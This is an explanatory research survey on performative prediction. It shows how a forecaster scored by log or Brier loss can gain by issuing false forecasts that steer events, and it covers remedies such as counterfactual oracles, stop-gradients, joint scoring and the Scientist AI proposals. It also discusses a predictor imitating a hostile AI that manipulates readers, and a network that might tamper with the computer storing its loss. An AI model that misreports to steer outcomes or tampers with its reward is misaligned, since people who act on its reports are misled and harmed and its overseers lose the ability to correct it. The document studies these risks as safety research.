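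Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a hostile AI, far more capable than people, that could fake any observation we might request. If humans have a 10% chance of solving some problem within a year, a predicted solution has only about a 1% chance of coming from the hostile AI. If humans have only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the AI is about ten times as likely as humans to be the source, so that figure rises to about 91%. The predicted text might then be an attempt to manipulate its readers. The predictor doesn't need to be as capable as the AI it imitates, since even a rough guess at what such an AI would write could be dangerous.

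One remedy the paper examines is to ask about a world in which a disaster had destroyed the chip factories, making powerful AI less likely to appear later. This can't reduce the probability that a hostile AI already exists and faked the evidence of the disaster. Training only on old data lowers that probability but leaves the predictor without recent knowledge. Engineers could also split a hard problem into many modest requests that humans could plausibly fulfill, but they couldn't feed the answers back in, because a sudden pile of finished research would suggest that an AI wrote it. If each request independently had a probability p of making the predictor imitate a hostile AI, they should expect this to happen after about 1/p requests. The paper concludes that conditioning can't safely elicit abilities beyond those of any conceivable human society.

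Scientist AI partly addresses this. The 2023 paper assumes that people can condition only on observations, such as a news report that no powerful AI exists, and a capable AI could fake the report. Contextualization is meant to let users condition on the fact itself. Users could also show the predictor a proposed solution and ask for the probability that it works, so it matters less who wrote the solution. Both uses depend on the untested premise that the predictor's factual statements mean what people take them to mean.

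If humans write the proposals, the predictor only has to judge them. If the outer code generates them by asking the predictor what a successful paper would contain, a hostile AI may again be the most likely author, and the predictor would have to detect text written to pass its evaluation.

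## What does a forecaster gain by misreporting when its forecast changes the event?

By misreporting, the forecaster can make the event easier to predict. Under log loss, an honest report minimizes expected loss when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. But when it does have an effect, a false report can push the event's probability toward 0 or 1, and the added certainty can reduce expected loss by more than the report's inaccuracy increases it.

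### Forecasts that stay true after publication

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, which begins with "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in ways that make it true (quoted in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2009).

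Other forecasts become false because people react to them. According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. But two papers from 1954 used a fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast can exist even if everyone reacts to it. Herbert Simon's paper was about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani's, *The Predictability of Social Events*, was about market prices.

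Let f(q) be the probability of a single event after somebody publishes the forecast q. A fixed point is a forecast with f(q) = q, which is still correct after people have reacted. If f is continuous, a fixed point must exist. Because f(q) is always between 0 and 1, the gap f(q) − q is at least zero at q = 0 and at most zero at q = 1, so it must equal zero for some q from 0 to 1. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

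A forecaster can't find the fixed point from the theorem alone. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that finding it in Grunberg and Modigliani's model requires knowing how the whole market works, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. The theorem's conditions can also fail. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

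There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, with

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

Of the forecasts 10%, 60% and 90%, whichever one the newspaper publishes will be correct, so it cannot choose between them by accuracy alone. The same is true for the marker that follows its forecasts.

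Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the many cases that would otherwise occur, so any forecast above 50% is followed by few cases, and any other forecast by many.

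Perdomo shows that a forecaster can partly avoid this problem by randomizing. Suppose it flips a coin to choose between forecasts of 50% and 51%. Many cases then occur half the time, so the forecasts are about right on average. Sorting the records by exact forecast would show that 50% was always too low and 51% always too high. But a test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike would find almost nothing wrong. Perdomo proves that efficient algorithms can always find randomized forecasts that pass large collections of such tests, however abruptly people react.

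### A false report with a better score

Now suppose the newspaper's readers react more simply, so that a forecast of q makes the probability of a bank run

f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

The only fixed point is 0.5. The expected log score is

S(q) = f(q) ln q + (1 − f(q)) ln(1 − q)

which is −0.693 for the honest forecast of 50%. But it is highest, at −0.665, for forecasts of about 16.5% and 83.5%. After a forecast of 16.5%, the true probability of a run is about 30%, so the best-scoring report is false by more than 13 percentage points.

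The derivative of the score shows why:

S′(q) = (f(q) − q) ÷ (q(1 − q)) + f′(q) × ln(q/(1 − q))

The first part, the accuracy part, always points from the report toward the current true probability. In the second, the steering part, the logarithm is the difference between the score if the run happens and the score if it doesn't, and f′(q), here 0.6, is how strongly the report moves the run's probability. This is the same two-term gradient as for performative prediction, with the sign reversed because the goal is to maximize a score.

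| Forecast | True probability | Accuracy part | Steering part | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | +3.79 | −1.77 | −0.729 |
| 16.5% | 29.9% | +0.97 | −0.97 | −0.665 |
| 30% | 38% | +0.38 | −0.51 | −0.679 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |

Both parts are zero at the honest forecast of 50%, but that forecast is a low point between two peaks. If the report drops to 49%, the accuracy part pushes it back toward 50% with a strength of 0.016, while the steering part pushes it further away with a strength of 0.024. The report therefore keeps falling until the two parts balance at 16.5%.

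If a run had a 30% chance whatever the newspaper printed, an honest forecast would score −0.610. Lowering the run's probability from 50% to 30% therefore raises the score by 0.083, while reporting 16.5% instead of 30% lowers it by 0.055. This leaves the forecaster with a net gain of 0.028 from misreporting. The forecaster can't avoid the 0.055 loss by reporting 30%, because printing that number would raise the true probability to 38%.

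The score also doesn't account for the harm a run does to the bank. A forecast of 83.5% leads to a run 70% of the time and scores exactly as well as a forecast of 16.5%.

The Brier score creates a stronger incentive to misreport. The best reports are 0% and 100%, although the true probabilities after them are 20% and 80%. Either report has an expected squared error of 0.20, while the honest report of 50% has the worst possible expected error, 0.25. Perdomo proves a general version of this: forecasts can pass every continuous test of calibration and still have the largest error of any forecasts in a comparison class. Perdomo treats this as a weakness of calibration as a goal, since a forecaster could lower its error by steering the outcome. The same example gives people who rely on forecasts to describe the world a reason to distrust the score.

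Self-defeating forecasts create the same incentive. In clinic A, 65% of patients recover without a nurse visit and 80% recover with one. Suppose nurses visit with probability 1 − q when the forecast of recovery is q. The true chance of recovery is then f(q) = 0.80 − 0.15q, and the honest forecast is 69.6%. Reporting 67.5% gives the best log score, because it brings a few more visits and raises the true chance to 69.9%.

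This small lie helps patients only because recovery was already the more likely outcome. For a more dangerous illness, with recovery rates of 20% without a visit and 35% with one, the honest forecast is 30.4%, but the highest-scoring report is 32.5%. Overstating the chance of recovery reduces nurse visits and makes death slightly more likely.

### How false the best report can be

No other strictly proper scoring rule removes the problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only honest reporting gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where that forecast is the only fixed point and another report scores better.

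The proof starts with an imaginary world in which any forecast is accurate once made. Strictly proper rules give different scores to different accurate forecasts, so some other forecast scores higher than the chosen one. The proof then changes the world slightly, moving outcomes toward the chosen forecast. Now only the chosen forecast is exactly accurate, but if the change is small enough, the other forecast still scores higher.

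Such environments are also typical. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between the extremes is the best report. For such a fixed point to be the best report, the steering part would have to be zero there, because the accuracy part is already zero at every fixed point. In the example above, the steering part is zero at 50% only because a 50% report gets the same log score whichever outcome occurs. If the fixed point were 30% and the slope of f only 0.2, the best report would be about 25%, and the true probability would be 29%.

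Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error of the best report. For a yes-or-no event, the bound is

|q − f(q)| ≤ |f′(q)| × |g(q)| ÷ g′(q)

where g(q) is the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't. For the Brier score, this limits the error to half the slope of f. For the log score, the limit works out at about 0.22 times the slope. With a slope of 0.6, these limits are 30 and 13.4 percentage points.

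The best log-score report in the newspaper example is wrong by almost exactly the bound of 13.4 points, because for a yes-or-no event the bound is the condition that accuracy and steering balance. The Brier bound is looser here, at 30 points when the best report is wrong by 20. In simulations with straight-line functions f, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the bounds were tight for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the largest error shrinks, because reports cannot go below 0% or above 100% and the event's probability follows the forecast more closely.

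A nearly accurate report can therefore still be far from the fully honest one. Suppose the function f, which gives the event's true probability for each forecast, has its only fixed point at 80% but stays close to the forecast elsewhere, so that a forecast of 0% leads to a true probability of 2.4%. Under the Brier score, reporting 0% has an expected error of 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest 80%. The best report makes the event very unlikely, whereas the only fully honest forecast makes it likely. If the slope of f can come arbitrarily close to 1, there is no useful limit on how far apart the best report and the fixed point can be.

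In the bank example with three fixed points, the log score is again higher when the outcome is more certain. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score −0.325, while an honest forecast of 60% scores −0.673. The highest-scoring report is about 97%, which leads to a run 94% of the time and scores −0.252. A forecaster maximizing its score would therefore issue this report and probably ruin the bank, even though it could have honestly forecast 10%.

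For events with more than two outcomes, the general bounds are usually loose. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with five outcomes and found the report that optimizes the Brier score in 948 of them. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, on a scale where two certain but contradictory forecasts are 1.41 apart. The bound based only on the strength of the forecaster's influence exceeded the actual distance by 0.40 on average. A version that also uses how far the report is from giving all five outcomes equal probability exceeded it by only 0.06, but calculating that version requires the forecaster's report.

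For yes-or-no events, a specially designed score could make the error negligible if the designer knows a limit on the slope of f. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential scoring rules, which penalize errors far more heavily at high probabilities than at low ones. In the newspaper example, under one of these rules, the best report is 52.5% and the true probability is 51.5%. But that rule penalizes an error near 75% about ten trillion times as heavily as an equal error near 25%, so training would barely correct the low forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every environment with a given limit on the forecast's influence.

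### Lies about the option nobody takes

Boeken and colleagues show that asking for a separate forecast for each action people might take makes a correct forecast possible again, but doesn't make it the best-scoring one. Once the action is fixed, the forecast may have no further influence on the outcome. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster could correctly predict many cases without distancing and few cases with it.

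Suppose a company chooses between two projects, with true chances of success of 50% and 25%, and picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses the first project, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first project and 25% for the second, the company chooses the second, and the expected squared error falls to 0.19. The company's chance of success halves, and nobody tests the false forecast because the first project never happens.

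A forecaster can score better with a false forecast even when people test it against the outcome. Suppose a hospital adopts a new drug only if the forecast risk of side effects is at most 20%, and otherwise keeps an old drug. The true risk is 25% with the new drug and 50% with the old one. If the forecaster reports 50%, the hospital keeps the old drug, so the forecast is accurate and its expected log score is −0.693. If the forecaster reports 20%, the hospital adopts the new drug and the expected score rises to −0.570, although the forecast understates the new drug's risk.

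Boeken and colleagues generalize this pattern in an impossibility theorem. Under some scoring rules, including the log and Brier scores, a slightly wrong forecast of an event that is easy to predict can score better than a perfect forecast of one that is hard to predict. The theorem shows that no ordinary scoring rule with this property makes the best-scoring report correct in every environment, even if the forecast affects only which action people choose. An ordinary score may still work in a particular environment, and they propose two remedies that use more information about the environment or a different kind of score.

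### Would an ordinary learner find such reports?

These theorems assume a forecaster that knows how people will react and chooses its report to maximize its expected score, but ordinary training may never produce one. In October 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about people who worry that a prediction machine will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. In the discussion that followed on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, commenters made good arguments on both sides.

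Demski had already given a reason for doubt in *Partial Agency* (2019). Suppose that on Monday a network could exaggerate the risk of a bank run, making that day's forecast slightly less accurate but Tuesday's question much easier. Rewarding Tuesday's good answer strengthens the parts of the network that produced it. It does not specifically strengthen the parts that exaggerated on Monday, and Monday's error weakens them. Reinforcement learning is different because it credits earlier actions for later rewards.

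The same reasoning applies to a single question, because the ordinary supervised gradient has only the accuracy part. In the newspaper example, that part moves a forecast of 16.5% up toward 30% and never lowers it to make the event more predictable.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), John Maxwell similarly expected a learning algorithm to treat records about itself like any other data, with no special awareness that its next answer would affect the world. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter on the post, agreed that this was likely if engineers trained the machine on existing records and then froze it. But Finnveden argued that if the machine made live predictions and its loss depended on what happened next, a method that tried random changes and kept those that reduced the loss would learn to exploit the machine's influence. Maxwell replied that this was closer to reinforcement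 learning and was not the design under discussion. Finnveden answered that engineers might set up such a system while believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

The two therefore disagreed more about which training setup to expect than about the mathematics. How quickly trial and error would find the false report depends on the scoring rule. In the newspaper example, individual log scores vary so much that the advantage of reporting 16.5% rather than 50% would exceed twice its standard error only after about 2,800 forecasts. Under the Brier score, the advantage of reporting 0% rather than 50% would pass that threshold after about 260. Either number is small for a system that answers millions of questions, although most of those answers would influence events far less.

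Another objection is that training might produce a network with goals of its own. Demski accepted that his argument does not rule this out, because a network that plans as a whole could receive credit on Tuesday for the machinery that exaggerated on Monday. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai suggested that a network might aim for a low recorded loss. It would give good answers throughout training, but once capable enough, it might tamper with the computer that stores the loss. Another commenter thought this unlikely because such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer, and training tends to find simpler goals first.

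A predictor could also arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts without any incentive to seek them, as Maxwell argued a month later in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. If a predictor believes that some forecasting machine is always right, it may revise its prediction of what the machine will forecast and how people will respond until that prediction is consistent. The result is a fixed point, even if the predictor never realizes that it is the machine.

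This danger is different from misreporting. In the newspaper example, such a predictor would settle on an honest 50%, not 16.5%. In the bank example with three fixed points, its first guess could determine whether it settles on 10% or 90%, and therefore whether the bank survives, even though training had rewarded neither outcome.

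## Which training and reporting rules remove the incentive to influence the event?

Several rules remove the incentive to influence the event, at least for a forecaster that only maximizes its score. Some stop a released forecast from affecting the score, and others cancel whatever the forecaster could gain by changing the event. The rules require different information about how people react to forecasts, and none determines which forecast to release when several would come true if released.

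### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a scoring rule for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. The oracle gives its answer, o, without knowing whether anyone will read it. With a small probability, an "erasure" then hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome, F, and scores the answer. Without an erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read the answer. The reward is therefore

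R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Only erasures count, and after an erasure the answer cannot affect F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which may differ from what happens when people do read it. Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.2 + 0.6q when the newspaper prints a forecast q, and 0.3 when it prints nothing. The oracle answers 0.3, and printing that answer raises the probability to 0.38.

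Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Forecasts that were erased before anyone read them had no effect on profits. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The only forecast for that company that would have been correct once published was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones.

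*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to be warned of harms they can still prevent. A counterfactual oracle loses no score for predicting a disaster that its readers then avert.

The method makes several demands on its users:

- Nobody can be able to manipulate the automatic scoring.
- Someone has to find out the true answer after each erasure. The oracle has no reason to answer "Will this treatment work?" well unless doctors try the treatment even when they haven't seen its answer.
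- After an erasure, people can't put the same question to a second oracle. The first might anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

Learning is also slow. If 1% of answers are erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. If depositors are used to a daily forecast, a missing one may also alarm them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. Readers then receive every answer, but the forecasts depend on how well the model describes a world without forecasts.

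### Treating the outcome as given

A stop-gradient removes the incentive even when people read every forecast. Training maximizes the expected score while treating f(q), the event's probability after a forecast of q, as a fixed number. This removes the part of the slope that comes from the forecast's effect on the event and keeps the accuracy part, which in the newspaper example is zero only at 50%.

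Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* why such training can settle only on a fixed point. When the forecast is q, the event has probability f(q). The forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have a better expected score against f(q). Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only a forecast equal to f(q) has the best expected score, so a stable forecast must satisfy q = f(q).

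One way to reach a fixed point is to replace each forecast with the probability it produced. Starting from 16.5%, the newspaper would print 29.9%, 37.9%, 42.8% and so on, closing 40% of the remaining gap to 50% each time. Near a fixed point, this converges if the slope of f is between −1 and 1. Small gradient steps need only a slope below 1, so they also converge for strongly self-defeating forecasts, where full replacement would overshoot.

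Ordinary supervised training already removes the incentive to influence the event, but Treutlein and Hudson list ways engineers could bring it back. A policy gradient that credits sampled forecasts with their scores also rewards them for their effect on the event. So does a method that learns the average score of each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest. A search over training settings could also favor algorithms that lower their loss by influencing events.

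A stop-gradient also doesn't control how the trained network finds a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson warn that an oracle might optimize outcomes to find one, and they conclude that the safest oracles predict only what they can't influence.

The paper's analysis of prediction markets shows another way to weaken the incentive. If a market publishes the average of 100 traders' forecasts and scores each trader separately, each report moves the published forecast only a hundredth as far as a single forecaster's would. Each trader's incentive to steer the event is therefore a hundredth as strong, and the market settles close to a fixed point.

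### A forecast for each response

Boeken and colleagues look for variables that separate the forecast from the outcome. Once we know these variables, learning the forecast doesn't change the probability we give the outcome. In their Covid-19 example, the variable is the government's decision on social distancing, so the forecaster gives one probability for each possible decision.

This works if the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the cases. It fails if the forecast also scares people into staying home. Boeken and colleagues prove that separation is necessary as well as sufficient if we know only which variables affect which others and want a guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

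Separation makes a correct forecast possible, but ordinary scores can still reward a forecaster for steering people toward the more predictable option. Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies.

The first pays the forecaster mainly for the decision maker's success:

score = U + Δ × S

In the score U + ΔS, U is the decision maker's utility and S is a proper score for the forecast of the chosen action, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. For example, suppose the company picks whichever of two projects has the higher forecast, and their true chances of success are 50% and 25%. U is 1 for a success, S is 1 minus the squared error, and Δ is 0.2. With honest forecasts, the company picks the first project and the expected score is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If the forecaster reports 20% for the first project,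 the company picks the second and the expected score is 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41.

The forecaster still has an incentive to influence the company's choice, but now it gains by leading the company to the better project. This requires someone to write down the company's utility correctly and to know a lower limit on the gap between actions. It also rewards a predictor for outcomes, which violates LawZero's ban on consequence signals. The forecast for the rejected second project can still be false, since reporting 10% instead of 25% changes nothing.

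The second remedy scores only the forecast's error. If an event has probability p, the expected squared error of a forecast q is

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and a forecaster can lower it by steering. Boeken and colleagues remove it with an estimate from repeated outcomes. If n independent outcomes follow the same forecast and the event happens in a share p̂ of them, the penalty is

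(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ (n − 1)

which equals (p − q)² on average. Two outcomes are enough. Suppose the newspaper prints the same forecast for two similar banks whose fates are independent. After an honest forecast of 50%, the penalty is 0.25 if both banks or neither have a run and −0.25 if exactly one does, so it averages zero. After a forecast of 0%, each bank has a 20% chance of a run, and the penalty is 1 if both have one and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.04. Honesty now wins, although the ordinary Brier score favored the forecast of 0%.

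This method works without separation if a correct forecast exists. But it needs comparable repeated events, so it can't be used to score a forecast about a single bank. If people respond in different ways, it needs at least two outcomes for each response that occurs.

Boeken and colleagues also confirm that an older method works. The scorer divides each score by the probability of the action taken. An action with probability P and score S contributes P × S/P = S to the average, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the action more or less likely. However, the decision maker must know these probabilities and must give every action, including terrible ones, a nonzero probability.

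### Rewarding a predictor for beating another

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to remove the incentive without specifying anyone's utility. Two or more predictors forecast the result of every available action, and each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. If a predictor steers people toward a more predictable action, every predictor's score rises and its own reward doesn't change.

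The table applies this to the company's two projects. The company uses the more favorable forecast for each project, and the last column gives predictor 2's squared error minus predictor 1's, averaged over outcomes.

| Predictor 1's forecasts | Predictor 2's forecasts | Project chosen | Reward of predictor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 50% and 25% | First | 0 |
| 20% and 25% | 50% and 25% | First | −0.09 |
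| 50% and 60% | 50% and 25% | Second | −0.12 |
| 20% and 25% | 20% and 25% | Second | 0 |
| 50% and 25% | 20% and 25% | First | +0.09 |

A predictor that lies alone loses, whether it understates the better project or overstates the worse one. If both predictors understate the better project, neither gains, and either could earn 0.09 by reporting honestly instead. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasts for it are honest. Forecasts for rejected actions may be somewhat wrong, although a rival can exploit a large enough error.

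Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this if it treats all actions, outcomes and predictors alike. Such an incentive for honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident. The proofs assume that all predictors know the same true probabilities, and Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work.

The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If a diner asks only about restaurants, a predictor could still influence the choice of meal. The decision maker can handle a long list by repeatedly comparing two halves and discarding one, which reduces 1,000 actions to one in about ten comparisons.

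Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialized neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson trained the predictors on log loss and deliberately let the gradient pass through the effect of their forecasts on the decision.

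Without zero-sum scoring, the predictors became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, because they steered it toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and utility both kept rising. The results held both when the predictor competed against an exact copy of itself and when dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) produced two slightly different predictors.

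In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to influence decisions and tried to train this out. Competing against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the steering part of the gradient. Two identical predictors always have equal scores, so changing the decision can't change the difference between them. The dropout version reduced the influence faster and further than removing the steering part, and led to higher utility for the decision maker, but its advantage over the exact copy was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate predictor gains when the decision maker takes an action on which the predictors differ.

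### Asking what would follow each forecast

The Scientist AI proposal separates predicting what a forecast would do from deciding which forecast to release. In the newspaper example, it works in three steps:

1. The outer code asks the predictor for the probability of a run under do(print q), for many values of q. An accurate predictor answers 38% for do(print 30%), 50% for do(print 50%) and 62% for do(print 70%).
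2. The code looks for a value of q that equals the predictor's answer, which here is only 50%.
3. If that forecast passes the check for harm, the code releases it.

Training scores first-step answers only by their distance from the posterior, as it does for questions about harm. Bengio and colleagues also require that no training signal flow back through a released forecast into the predictor, even when the predictor simulates a chain of events that includes its own forecast.

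Stop-gradient training and this method are both meant to reach fixed points. Gradient training converges to one, but the outer code can examine many forecasts before releasing any, so it can find several fixed points and compare them.

### Choosing among correct forecasts

When there are several fixed points, whoever picks the forecast also picks the outcome. In the bank example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct, different rules lead to very different forecasts.

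| Rule for choosing | Forecast released and resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|
| Least predicted harm, counting a run as harm | 10% |
| Least commitment about the future | 60% |
| Best log score among correct forecasts | 10% or 90%, which tie |
| Stop-gradient training with small steps | 10% from a start below 60%, 90% from a start above it |

LawZero suggested the first two rules. Bengio and colleagues proposed the first, as an audited criterion, in July 2026, and Fornasiere and colleagues proposed the second in March of that year. For a yes-or-no event, a natural reading of the second rule is that it selects the forecast closest to 50%.

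The March rule doesn't favor any outcome, so nobody has to define harm. But its forecasts can still cause harm, and here the rule makes a run six times as likely as the safest correct forecast would. The harm check might block this forecast. If the chance of a run is 30% when the newspaper prints nothing, printing a 60% forecast multiplies the odds of a run by 3.5, which would exceed a strict enough threshold.

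Choosing the least harmful forecast gives the bank its best chance of surviving, but it means the outer code selects an output for its effects. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the criterion is written down where people can inspect it. The criterion still has to cover the right harms. If it counted only bank runs, the code would favor reassuring forecasts even for a fraudulent bank that regulators ought to close.

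Oesterheld and colleagues mention the more cautious option of using such a system only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. There can be only one fixed point if the slope of f always stays between −1 and 1 by some margin. This condition excludes many panics, in which a small rise in the forecast can raise the event's probability by a larger amount. In the bank example, the slope at 60% is about 1.2.

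### When no forecast is correct

If no fixed point exists, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the outer code release the forecast q with roughly the smallest gap between q and the predictor's answer under do(release q). An example from Hudson shows how badly this can go. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high because it leads to extra care, and any forecast of 70% or below is too low because it doesn't. The gap is smallest at 70%, so the rule would release a forecast at or just below 70%, and these patients would miss the care that lowers their risk.

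The gap is smallest at a forecast of 70%, where the patient gets no extra care, the risk of death is 90%, and the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points. At 71%, the patient would get extra care and the risk would fall to 20%, so the forecast would be wrong by 51 points. The fallback therefore releases the 70% forecast, which leaves the patient at the higher risk. Hudson points out that a forecaster maximizing its score would choose the same number. The harm check might not block it, because if staff also give no extra care when they receive no forecast, releasing 70% is no more dangerous than releasing nothing.

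Audited criteria could override the fallback, but releasing 71% would mean knowingly reporting a false number to get a good result. It would be better to give staff both conditional forecasts, 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The predictor can supply these because they are answers about do(extra care), and they remain correct whichever treatment the staff choose.

### Learning the effects of unreleased forecasts

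All of this depends on accurate answers about do(release q). In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues called obtaining those answers an open problem. The records from before deployment contain no forecasts from the new system, only forecasts by people, who usually had reasons for what they published.

Suppose half of all banks are weak and have a 60% chance of a run, while the rest have a 10% chance, whatever the newspapers print. If newspapers printed warnings only about weak banks, runs would follow 60% of the warnings on record. But for a bank of unknown strength, the correct probability of a run under do(print a warning) is 35%, because the warning has no effect. To get this right, the predictor has to infer why newspapers printed their warnings.

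If the future follows the same causal mechanisms as the past, as the proposal requires, depositors will respond to the new system for the same kinds of reasons that they responded to newspapers, but the records may not show how much they would trust it. Suppose the predictor gives equal weight to two theories: the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.6q, or it is 30% whatever the newspaper prints. Its average answer is 0.25 + 0.3q, so the outer code releases 35.7%. The actual chance is then 41.4% if the first theory is true and 30% if the second is. The forecast agrees with the predictor's beliefs but is wrong by almost six points under either theory.

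In July, Bengio and colleagues proposed two kinds of training data. Engineers could use small causal models to generate questions about interventions, written with do(·), and calculate the answers. They could also set up toy situations in which forecasts influence events and record the results. Releasing forecasts at random in these situations would separate the forecasts' effects from the reasons for issuing them. If an event had a 38% chance of happening after a 30% forecast and a 44% chance after a 40% forecast, engineers would need to release each forecast about 540 times for the difference to reach twice its standard error. They could run such tests with small wagers or website traffic but not with national bank runs, so the predictor would have to generalize from small cases to large ones.

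## What happens when a deployed predictor is retrained on or selected by later outcomes?

Retraining on later outcomes moves a predictor toward forecasts that are still correct after release. Engineers often combine this with selecting among versions by how well each one scored in use. Unlike retraining, selection rewards a version for its influence on events, so it favors forecasts that make events easier to predict.

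### Retraining and selection on the same newspaper

In the earlier newspaper example, a forecast of q makes the probability of a bank run 0.2 + 0.6q. If the newspaper starts by printing 90% and engineers retrain each version on only the newest records, each version prints the probability of a run that the previous version's forecast produced. The forecasts therefore approach the fixed point at 50%. Retraining never compares the effects of printing different numbers.

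Now suppose the engineers build three versions each round. One prints the current forecast, one prints five percentage points more, and one prints five points less. They release the versions in different towns with similar banks and keep whichever has the best average log score. The table assumes they collect enough forecasts to measure these averages accurately.

| Round | Retraining from 90% | Selection from 90% | Retraining from 45% | Selection from 45% |
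|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 85% | 47% | 40% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 85% | 48.2% | 35% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 85% | 48.9% | 30% |
| Eventually | 50% | 85% | 50% | 15% |

With smaller steps, selection would settle at about 83.5% or 16.5%, the two false reports with the best expected log score. This would happen even if the engineers didn't know that forecasts affect banks, because they only see which version scored better.

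Selection has this effect because each version is scored on outcomes that it helped to cause. If engineers scored every version on the same records, no version could gain by influencing them. Suppose the newspaper has been printing 85%, so 71% of the banks in its records had runs. On these records, a candidate that predicts 71% has an average log score of −0.602, compared with −0.666 for 85% and −0.693 for 50%. Selecting the best candidate then gives the same result as retraining.

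### Stable and optimal models

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the two end points, performative optimality and performative stability, in the 2020 paper that founded the study of performative prediction. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, restate the definitions using the distribution map D(θ). A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about, and the gradient of this risk includes the steering term. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model, θ_PS, has the lowest average loss on records from D(θ_PS), with that distribution held fixed. For the newspaper, 50% is stable because no other number better fits the records that follow from printing 50%. Under log loss, the performatively optimal forecasts are 16.5% and 83.5%.

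Engineers can check that a model is stable using only the data that results from deploying it, but to check that it is optimal they have to compare it with every other model, each on the data that would result from deploying that model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding the optimum therefore usually requires exploring how the world reacts to many models, whereas retraining can often reach a stable point quickly.

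Retraining is guaranteed to converge to a stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. The strong convexity γ measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and so how firmly a dataset determines the best model. The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data change.

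Suppose two models differ by a distance d. The data they bring about differ by at most εd, so the gradients on those data differ by at most βεd. After retraining, the two new models differ by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is less than 1, meaning that the world reacts to the model less strongly than the data determine the model, each round brings the models closer together, and every starting point leads to the same stable model.

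For the newspaper under squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.6. The condition therefore holds.

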